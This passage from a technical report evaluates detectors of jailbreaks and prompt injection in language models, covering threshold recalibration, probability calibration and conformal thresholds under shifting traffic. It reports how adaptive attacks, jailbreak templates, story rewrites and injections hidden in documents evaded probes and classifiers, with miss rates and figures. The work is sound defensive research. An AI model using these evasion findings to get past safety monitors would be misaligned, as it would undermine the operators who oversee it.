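| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
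| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 fell further than AUROC. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and benign prompts in similar wording, F1 fell by 0.366 and AUROC by 0.135. This comparison is weak evidence because the two metrics use different scales. The drop in AUROC means that the average share of benign prompts scoring above a harmful one rose from 1.5% to 15%, so the detector also became much worse at separating the two. A new threshold recovered only 0.105 of the lost F1.

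F1 also changes with the share of harmful prompts in the test data. Luo and colleagues gave both classes equal weight, both when choosing the threshold on the original data and when computing F1 on WildJailbreak. The frozen threshold gave an F1 of 0.790, against 0.796 for the best threshold, so almost none of the remaining error came from where the threshold was set. For another of the six scores they compared, the frozen threshold gave 0.420 and the best threshold 0.725, so the misplaced threshold was a serious problem.

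Threshold placement mattered more when the false-positive limit was strict. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) on 500 benign prompts gave 1.2% on new prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, the same threshold gave an FPR of 0.2% and detected 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% at the best threshold. Even with recalibration, the detector would have missed three quarters of the harmful prompts.

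### Unfamiliar attacks

A new jailbreak leaves benign scores unchanged, so recalibrating to the same false-alarm budget would give the same threshold. By the definition above, the whole drop in detection is lost separation. The operator can still lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also causes more false alarms.

Sometimes a small increase in the false positive rate (FPR) is enough to restore detection. Tehabsim and colleagues found attack families with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but detection below 20%. In one of these cases, raising the FPR by two percentage points was enough to detect every attack.

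In other cases, the drawbacks are too great to accept. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, reading only the final token, and fixed the threshold at 0.5. Doda then wrapped harmful requests that the probes had not seen in jailbreak templates, such as instructions to play a role, and took benign prompts on sensitive subjects from XSTest.

| Model | FPR on XSTest | Detection, plain requests | Detection, same requests in templates |
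|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | 36.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also raise the FPR on XSTest, which is already between 23% and 36%. The FPR on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because XSTest is deliberately difficult. Doda doesn't report detection at a common FPR.

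The best evidence that the detector itself causes the misses is that another method did better with the same activations. Doda fitted two simple sequence models to the activations across the user's message, one for harmful prompts and one for benign ones, and scored each request by which model fitted it better. On Llama, this detected 98.1% of wrapped requests with an FPR of 9.5% on XSTest. To reach 98.1%, the final-token probe would need a lower threshold, at which its FPR would be at least 23%. The activations therefore contained information that the final-token probe missed. In the missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe gave a high score at that point in the text. Using the highest score over all tokens didn't solve the problem, because it also flagged every XSTest prompt.

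An attacker who optimises prompts against the detector can push all their scores below the threshold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. An adaptive attack lowered the scores by 66 points on average, and the probe blocked none of 300 attacked prompts. The highest-scoring attacked prompt reached −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. That threshold already flagged 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts, although its designers had set it to flag 1% of a general collection of instructions. Lowering it enough to catch even one attacked prompt would flag at least 26% of the benign prompts.

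Kramár and colleagues used a milder test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story and an automatic check confirmed that the response was still harmful. Their selected probe missed 42% of these, compared with 8.6% of the original attacks.

### Successful and failed attacks

A detection rate can also overstate protection because it counts attacks that would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues gave Llama 100 harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates, and had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, label the responses. Llama gave harmful responses to 5 of the plain requests and 27 of the wrapped ones. The detector's AUROC for separating harmful requests from benign ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803 with the templates.

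Among the wrapped harmful requests, a successful attack scored above a failed one only 22% of the time. At a threshold with a 5.7% FPR, the detector blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones, so 23 of the 27 successful attacks passed. At an 11.1% FPR, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones. Lowering the threshold therefore mostly caught more attacks that posed no danger. Karne's linear probe had the same weakness, catching many more of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered.

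The 22% is based on only 27 successes, so its 95% interval is wide, from 11% to 34%. A second automatic judge labeled 14 attacks as successful, and the figure was again 22%. The reversal didn't appear on Mistral, which answered most of the harmful requests even without a template. Its successful attacks scored about the same as its failed ones.

Despite this ordering, the detector still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking at the same FPR. But because of the ordering, a tester should generate the model's responses and report detection separately for attacks that succeed. Training on success instead of harmful intent can change the ordering. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier this way on the same internal measurements, and it ranked successes above failures 87.5% of the time for templates it had not seen and 72.5% of the time on WildJailbreak.

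### When to move the threshold and when to retrain

The change in the two rates at the frozen threshold often settles the question before anyone looks for a better one. Lowering a threshold can never reduce either rate, and this gives the following rule for changes too large to be sampling error:

| FPR on withheld data | Detection on withheld data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Retrain or replace the detector, since no threshold restores the original operating point |
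| Rises | Rises | Raise the threshold to meet the budget, then compare detection with the original |
| Falls | Falls | Lower the threshold to meet the budget, then compare detection with the original |
| Unchanged | Falls | Lower the threshold only if the extra detections justify the extra false alarms; otherwise retrain |
| Rises | Unchanged | Raise the threshold to meet the budget, and retrain if detection becomes too low |

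Recalibration is enough in the second and third rows if detection at the new threshold is close to its original value. Evaluators should decide before the test how close it must be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts a ranking as near chance if its AUROC is below 0.60 or its confidence interval includes 0.5. When the ranking is near chance, as with Luo and colleagues' encoded prompts, it is not worth searching for a new threshold.

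If a new threshold works for long prompts but not short ones, the operator needs a separate threshold for each format and a reliable way to tell the formats apart. Attackers can also choose their format, so they will tend to use the one the detector handles worst.

Retraining helps most when it targets the specific failure. Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but Kramár and colleagues put the cost at 22 times that of training on short prompts. Their selected probe used a different pooling rule and missed 3.0% without training on long prompts. David and colleagues recovered 8.4 of the 12 points lost to typing errors by adding such errors to the training prompts. They reduced the loss further, to 0.6 points, by appending a fixed 30-token text to the user's message and training the probe to read at the end of that text. The underlying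 model then generates its response without the added text.

General-purpose remedies have worked less well. Fomin tested seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training datasets, such as reweighting examples. Their effects on average accuracy on withheld datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

A retrained probe needs a new test as well as a new threshold. An attack family or format that guided the retraining is no longer unfamiliar, so the operator has to withhold a different one to learn how the detector will handle attacks and formats it hasn't seen.

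## Converting scores into probabilities

A reviewer may want to know how likely an alarm is to be real misuse. A threshold alone doesn't provide this probability, so the operator has to fit a map from scores to probabilities using labelled examples. This map is more fragile than a threshold because it depends on how common misuse is and on the scores of harmful requests as well as benign ones.

### When a threshold is enough

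An operator who only wants to limit false alarms doesn't need probabilities of harm. Berlin puts different versions of a detector on a common scale based on benign traffic. Its calibrator converts each score into the share of benign traffic that scores higher and outputs the base-10 logarithm of that share, so −3 means that one benign request in 1,000 scores that high. This scale requires no harmful examples, and a change in the prevalence of misuse doesn't affect it.

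Probabilities become useful when the response to a request depends on costs. Let $C_{\text{FP}}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a miss and $p$ the probability that a request is harmful. An alarm costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}$ on average, and letting the request pass costs $p\,C_{\text{FN}}$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FN}}+C_{\text{FP}}},$$

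which is also the cut-off in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.1%. If the operator later decides that a miss is only 100 times as bad, the cut-off moves to about 1% and the map stays the same. Cut-offs this low mean that the map must be accurate for very small probabilities, which is where it is hardest to check.

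With only one possible response, the operator can still avoid the map by choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled data. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, writes this cost as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\lambda\,(\text{miss rate}),$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Gao describes a similar objective that also subtracts the cost of running the monitor. Probabilities are worth the extra work when the operator wants to combine the score with other evidence, such as an account's history, or sort alarms from several detectors into one queue.

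### Three ways to fit the map

Platt scaling passes the score through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

$$\hat p(s) = \sigma(As+B).$$

The operator chooses $A$ and $B$ to maximise the likelihood of the labels in a calibration set, which amounts to logistic regression with the score as its only input. The method assumes that the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise linearly with the score. This holds exactly in the earlier example of normally distributed scores with means 0 and 2 and equal spread. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the log-odds in that example are $2s-2$. If the harmful scores were more spread out, as they may well be when they come from many attack families, the log-odds would contain an $s^2$ term that Platt scaling can't represent. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which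 Platt scaling becomes well calibrated as the calibration set grows.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature $\tau$:

$$\hat p(s) = \sigma(s/\tau).$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the constant $B$ fixed at zero. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A score of 0 always gives 0.5, so the method assumes that the probabilities may be too extreme or too close to 0.5 but aren't skewed towards either class. Probes' probabilities probably tend to be too extreme, because with thousands of activation entries and only a few thousand training prompts, logistic regression can separate the two classes almost perfectly, which inflates its weights.

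Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration examples by score and give each its own block, with a value of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is benign.
2. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and use the average of their labels.
3. Repeat until the values never decrease.

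For the ten benign and five harmful scores in the report's first example, the result is:

| Scores | Benign | Harmful | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 to 2.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2.6 to 3.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3.9 to 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The fitted probability of 1 is based on two examples. Every score above 4.5 also gets a probability of 1, because the fitted curve is flat beyond the calibration data. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that isotonic regression overfits small calibration sets, while Platt scaling makes better use of limited data if the sigmoid is the right shape. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* sets a minimum of 200 calibration examples for isotonic regression. Even if all 200 were benign, only about two would score above a threshold set for a 1% FPR.

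### Changes in prevalence

Bayes' rule separates what the map depends on into two terms. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of harmful and benign scores, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} .$$

A change in prevalence from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ affects only the first term. The log-odds therefore change by the same amount at every score,

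$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

and adding $\Delta$ corrects the map.

The correction can be large, because calibration sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and benign requests while real traffic contains few harmful ones. A probability of 0.9 calibrated at 50% prevalence means odds of 9 to 1. At 0.1% prevalence, the odds are 999 times lower, or $9/999 \approx 0.009$, so the probability is also about 0.009.

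| Probability stated at 50% prevalence | Actual probability at 1% prevalence | Actual probability at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

With Platt scaling, the operator adds $\Delta$, here −6.9, to $B$. Temperature scaling has no constant to adjust, so the operator has to add one. With isotonic regression, the operator can correct each step separately, but steps at 0 and 1 don't move because their log-odds are infinite. The two harmful examples at the top of the small data set would still produce a probability of 1 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

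A larger calibration set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples, and isotonic regression merges the highest scores into a block of 140 harmful examples and one benign example. The fitted probability is 99.3%, which becomes 12% after correction to 0.1% prevalence. The corrected probability would be 6.5% with two benign examples in the block and 100% with none. The probability that a reviewer sees on the most serious alarms can therefore depend on whether the sample included one unusual benign prompt.

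The correction also requires the new prevalence, which is hard to estimate without labels. An estimate that is three times too high makes small probabilities about three times too high.

### Changes in the scores

When the distribution of harmful or benign scores changes, the second term of Bayes' rule changes, and adding a constant is usually not enough to correct the map. Suppose new attacks lower the mean harmful score in the normal example from 2 to 1. With equal class sizes, the correct log-odds change from $2s-2$ to $s-0.5$. At a score of 3, the old map gives 98% instead of the correct 92%, and at a score of 0 it gives 12% instead of 38%. Raising or lowering the whole map would fix one error and worsen the other. A new Platt fit would correct both, but it needs labelled examples of the new attacks.

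A uniform shift is an exception. If every score rises by 0.5, the correct log-odds become $2s-3$, as if the odds of harm had fallen by a factor of 2.7. An operator who looks only at the probabilities can't distinguish the shift from a drop in prevalence. The difference matters because only the upward shift raises the FPR at the old threshold.

Calibration tends to deteriorate when the data changes, a finding that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) traces to work by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reported overconfident predictions from detectors that read text, with significant miscalibration under adversarial conditions.

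Luo and colleagues used their attention-based detector to test whether Platt scaling fitted on the original data would carry over to changed data. They measured calibration partly by the slope of a logistic regression of the true labels on the stated log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means overconfidence. Before scaling, the slope was 0.545, so a stated probability of 99% corresponded to an actual probability of about 92%, ignoring the intercept. Platt scaling brought the slope to 1.019 on the original kind of data and improved calibration on five of the changed test sets.

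On an English control set, however, the same map made the probabilities less accurate. The detector ranked these prompts very well, with an AUROC of 0.987, and its slope was 0.761. The map applied the stronger correction that the original data had needed, which raised the slope to 1.488 and made the detector underconfident. The average gap between stated and observed probabilities rose from 0.041 to 0.171, so a good ranking is not evidence that an old probability map still works.

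### Why the map cannot improve detection

Applying a strictly increasing map, such as the sigmoid, to both the score and the threshold leaves the alarms unchanged, so the detection rate at any given FPR stays the same. Platt scaling with a positive $A$ and temperature scaling are both strictly increasing. Hu applied temperature scaling to six language models used as text moderators, which reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions.

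*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found the same with phishing detectors that read emails. With a target FPR of 1%, a fine-tuned BERT model (a small text classifier) had an actual FPR of 0.8% and caught 99.6% of the harmful emails, with or without temperature scaling. Isotonic regression raised the FPR to 1.3%.

Isotonic regression can change the operating point because it gives whole ranges of scores the same probability. In the 15-example data set, a raw threshold of 3.0 gives a 10% FPR and 60% detection. After isotonic regression, scores from 2.6 to 3.6 all get a probability of 0.5, so the operator must flag either all the examples in that range, for a 20% FPR and 80% detection, or none of them, for a 0% FPR and 40% detection. It is safer to set the threshold on the raw score and use the isotonic probabilities only for display.

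Calibration can appear to improve detection when it has only moved the threshold. On WildJailbreak, Luo and colleagues' Platt map raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.667, close to the 0.678 of the best possible threshold. They kept the cut-off at 0.5 but rescaled the scores, so the cut-off corresponded to a different raw score. Moving the raw threshold directly would have produced the same improvement.

### Measuring calibration error

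The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big| ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ examples, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated probability and $\bar y_b$ is the share that are harmful.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of linear probes that judge whether medical statements are correct, across four language models and four writing styles. Average ECE was 0.341 before calibration, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, which probably overfitted. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 model-style combinations were still above 0.05, a conventional limit for good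 calibration.

That limit is too strict for their sample size. They fitted each map on about 100 statements and tested it on another 100. With so few statements spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance, so Platt scaling may have worked better than its ECE of 0.135 suggests. The threshold results are more worrying because, for one model, the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles.

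Good ranking did not ensure good calibration in other probes either. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) monitored language models' answers to physics questions and found that combining activations with other features gave the highest AUROC but also the highest ECE, 0.171. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' calibration varied by dataset and that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes of conversations.

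A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a detector is useful. At 0.1% prevalence, a detector that assigns every request a probability of 0.001 has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate misuse from ordinary use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, and on log loss, both of which reward informative predictions. But at very low prevalence, benign requests dominate these averages too.

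Pooling harmful and benign items can also hide which kind of error a detector makes. In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of them. OLMo-2-7B had a much lower overall ECE of 0.127 but missed 54% of harmful items.

A more direct check is to label a sample of requests whose predicted probabilities are near the cut-off and compare their average predicted probability with the share that are harmful. This can't reveal attacks that the detector scores near zero, because they are far from the cut-off and greatly outnumbered by benign requests. The operator has to test the detector on known attacks to find those.

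### Confident misses in prompt-injection detectors

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) ran such a test on three public prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. These detectors classify text, not activations, so their error rates don't carry over to probes, but the arithmetic of pooled averages applies to any detector.

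Biswas proved that if a detector assigns probabilities near zero to $m$ attacks in a test set of $N$ examples, those attacks add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE. If one example in 1,000 is an attack, missing every attack therefore adds at most 0.001. The larger Prompt-Guard-2, for example, had a pooled ECE of 0.062 on 778 benign documents and 60 containing injected scams or misinformation, but its error on the 60 attacks alone was 0.907.

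The second number, 0.907, is computed only on attacks, so it equals one minus the average probability the detector assigned. A detector that gave every document the test set's true prevalence of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.928. The 0.907 therefore shows that the detector assigned very low probabilities to attacks, which isn't the same as miscalibration. The detector ranked documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.894.

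Biswas also averaged one minus the stated probability over missed attacks, and found values between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it. High values were partly guaranteed, because a missed attack must score below the threshold and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But most misses weren't close to the threshold either, since their average probabilities were roughly 0.001 to 0.007. A system that forwards only uncertain cases, such as those near 0.5, to a stronger classifier would let these attacks through.

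Biswas set each threshold for a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed for testing. The hardest test was indirect hijacking, in which an instruction hidden in a document changes the form of the model's output, for example by making it reply in emoji or code. Biswas then set a new threshold for a 1% FPR on the benign documents. The last row of the table shows Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Biswas prompted to act as a detector.

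| Detector | AUROC | FPR, frozen threshold | Missed, frozen threshold | Missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | not reported |

With their thresholds frozen, the three dedicated detectors missed 69% to 97% of the attacks and flagged too many benign documents. Resetting the thresholds to restore the 1% FPR raised the miss rates to between 96% and 100%, so no threshold within that budget catches more than a few of the attacks. ProtectAI-v2 ranked the average attack below the average benign document. In a separate experiment, its average score for harmless-sounding hijack instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when Biswas embedded them in documents.

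The choice of calibration data mattered more for injected scams and misinformation. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of these attacks when its threshold was set on ordinary prompts, 68% when it was set on the benign documents, and 85% when it was set on the benign half of a jailbreak collection. It missed all of them when the threshold was set on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain typical injection words.

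A better threshold would probably not fix all of the prompted model's misses, although Biswas attributes them entirely to a misplaced threshold because the model's AUROC was 0.909. If both classes had normal scores with equal spread, this AUROC would correspond to about 33% detection at a 1% FPR. A new threshold might therefore raise detection above the measured 19.5% and still miss most of the attacks.

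## Conformal thresholds and the assumption of exchangeability

Conformal p-values also put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but unlike probabilities of harm, they require only benign examples. An operator who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below the false-positive budget will stay within that budget on average, whatever probe produced the scores. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration requests and the new request would not change their joint distribution. Changes in traffic break this assumption, and the available fixes require information that is hard to get for misuse detectors.

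### The p-value and its proof

Suppose a frozen probe gives $m$ benign calibration requests the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The conformal p-value of a new request $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{m+1}.$$

A small p-value means few benign requests score as high as $x$. The 1s in the numerator and denominator count the new request itself.

The ten benign scores in the first example were 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6. If a new request scores 3.1, one calibration score is at least as high, so the p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. If it scores 3.9, no calibration score is as high, so the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. With a 10% budget, only scores above 3.6 raise an alarm.

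To prove the guarantee, suppose the new request is benign and rank all $m+1$ scores from highest to lowest. If no two scores are equal, $p(x)$ is the new request's rank divided by $m+1$. Exchangeability makes the new request equally likely to hold each rank. It raises an alarm if its rank is at most $\alpha(m+1)$, so

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{benign}) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor}{m+1} \le \alpha .$$

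In the example, one rank out of 11 raises an alarm, so the alarm rate is 9.1%. If scores tie, the formula gives the new request the lowest of the tied ranks. This can only increase the p-value, so the bound still holds.

The rule amounts to setting $T$ at the $k$-th highest calibration score, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor$. If $k$ is zero, the detector never raises an alarm. A 1% false-alarm limit therefore needs at least 99 benign examples, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. These minimums are about a third of those for certifying a single threshold at 95% confidence, because the conformal guarantee is weaker.

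### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the average false-positive rate (FPR) over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. With 10,000 benign prompts and a 0.1% budget, the conformal threshold is the tenth-highest score. Its true FPR averages 0.10%, but as calculated earlier, any one sample has a 46% chance of giving an FPR above the budget. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an average guarantee may not satisfy a company that has only one calibration set. They construct adjusted p-values that keep the FPR within every possible budget at once, with a chosen confidence. An operator can then choose the budget after looking at the scores, which the bound for a single preselected rank doesn't allow. Gao notes that such high-confidence bounds require independent calibration examples, so exchangeability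 alone is not enough.

Because every new request is compared with the same calibration set, the p-values are also slightly correlated. This matters when an operator combines many of them to test whether a batch of traffic is unusual. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size. The effect is negligible for twenty requests from one account and 10,000 calibration prompts.

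The FPR is also an average over all kinds of benign request. Unless the operator calibrates each group separately, a 1% FPR can average 0.5% for general requests and 5.5% for cybersecurity questions. The guarantee also does not cover detection. Replacing the probe's scores with random numbers would still satisfy it, but the detection rate would be no higher than the FPR.

A p-value is also not the probability that a request is benign. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, at least about 99% of requests with p-values of 0.01 or less are benign.

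### Evidence from phishing detectors

Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on three classifiers of phishing and spam emails. The classifiers read text, so the results show how the calibration rule behaves but not how well activation probes detect misuse. The false-positive budget was 1%. They set the conformal threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails and an ordinary threshold using a separate validation set.

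| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR / detection, ordinary threshold | FPR / detection, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% / 88.2% | 0.5% / 73.2% |

Conformal calibration brought all three classifiers within the budget, but part of its advantage probably comes from how it handles ties. Chance can't explain Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate, because a classifier with a true rate that high would almost never flag 1% or less of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails. More likely, many legitimate emails share the score at the 99th percentile, and the ordinary rule flagged them all because its alarm range included that score. The conformal formula moves the threshold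 up to the next value. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold at the same boundary would make identical decisions.

Coarse scores also leave part of the false-positive budget unused. Claude's FPR was 0.8% with a budget of either 1% or 5%, because no available threshold fell in between. GPT-4o's was 0.1% for budgets from 0.1% to 1%, and Bista and colleagues would reject that version because it misses too many positives. Breaking ties at random raised its detection rate to 80.0% with an FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. In misuse detection, an attacker could exploit this by resending a request until it passed. An activation probe's raw scores are nearly continuous, like BERT's, so the gain from a conformal threshold would probably be small.

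Bista and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on legitimate emails from one source and testing on those from another. When BERT was calibrated on Enron emails and tested on SpamAssassin emails, its FPR was 2.1%, or 17 false alarms in 801 emails, where the budget allows eight. When both sets came from SpamAssassin, its FPR was 1.1%. GPT-4o reached 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

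### How much a change in traffic can raise the FPR

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. One such event is that a benign request scores above $T$. If the old and new distributions of benign scores are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(s > T) \le P_{\text{old}}(s > T) + \varepsilon ,$$

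and the average FPR is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. A 1% budget and a 3% distance therefore allow an FPR of 4%. The actual rate comes close to this limit if, for example, a new application supplies 3% of benign traffic and all its requests score above the threshold, which gives $0.97 \times 1\% + 3\% = 3.97\%$.

The bound is usually much too pessimistic. In the earlier example of a uniform shift, benign scores rose by half a standard deviation and the FPR rose from 1% to 3.4%. The distance between the two score distributions is about 20%, so the bound would have allowed an FPR of about 21%. With a target FPR of 0.1%, the bound allows 31 times the intended number of false alarms even if the distance is only 3%. The operator also has to know $\varepsilon$, and estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point takes at least as much confirmed benign traffic as measuring the new FPR directly.

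The distance should be measured on scores, not on requests. In the email study, a simple classifier identified an email's source with 97.7% accuracy. If it could tell Enron from SpamAssassin emails with the same accuracy, the distance between the emails would be at least 95%, and the bound would be useless. The scores evidently changed much less, since the FPR rose only to 2.1%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a version that suits gradual drift. The operator assigns each calibration request a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, and computes

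$$p(x) = \frac{1+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge s(x)]}{1+\sum_i w_i} .$$

The average FPR is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the whole score sequence changes when calibration request $i$ and the new request trade places. For independent requests, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two scores. With equal weights and a 3% distance, this gives a limit of about 7%, which is worse than the simple bound. The benefit comes from giving old requests less weight, because their distribution is likely to differ most from the current one.

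On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. Weighting doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee if the data are exchangeable, but it reduces the effective sample size. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm budget can raise an alarm only if the weights add up to at least 999. If each request's weight is a fixed fraction of the next newer one's, that fraction must be at least 0.999, so the operator needs a steady supply of recently confirmed benign requests. The method also can't help right after a sudden change, when there are no data from after the change.

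The way an operator confirms benign requests can break exchangeability. Suppose an operator with a 1% budget recalibrates every month using only requests that did not raise an alarm. The highest-scoring 1% of benign requests are then missing from the sample, so the new threshold gives an FPR of 2%. After twelve such recalibrations, the FPR reaches 12% even if traffic never changes. Bista and colleagues warn of this kind of selection bias in emails confirmed as legitimate, and recommend sampling so that the calibration set resembles the traffic.

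### Reweighting by density ratios

If the operator knows how the mix of benign requests has changed, the calibration set can be reweighted to match. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in new traffic}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}} .$$

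For a misuse detector, both densities should describe benign requests only. The p-value becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge s(x)]}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)} .$$

With exact weights, this restores the original guarantee. In the earlier example, 10% of benign requests were cybersecurity questions, and the share then grew to 30%. Each cybersecurity question in the calibration set gets a weight of $30/10 = 3$, and each general request gets $70/90 \approx 0.78$. The weighted share of calibration requests above the old threshold is 2%, which is the FPR on the new traffic, so the operator can raise the threshold until the weighted share is 1%. Unequal weights make the sample less informative. By a common approximation, 10,000 requests with these weights are worth

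$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 6{,}900$$

equally weighted ones.

When the ratio is unknown, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. Each input's weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is new. They tested this on measurements of aircraft-wing noise with five input variables and an error target of 10%. A shift in the inputs raised the error of ordinary conformal intervals to 17.8%, and estimated weights reduced it to 9.0%.

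An activation vector may have 8,192 entries instead of five, and Tibshirani and colleagues describe estimating a ratio of two high-dimensional densities as difficult. With so many entries, a classifier can separate two samples almost perfectly using differences that don't affect the probe's score. Its probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, and a few requests receive nearly all the weight. This began to happen even with five variables, where one type of classifier gave probabilities of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, and Tibshirani and colleagues capped them to avoid infinite weights. If 20 of 10,000 calibration requests carry almost all the weight, they are too few to set a threshold for even a 1% budget.

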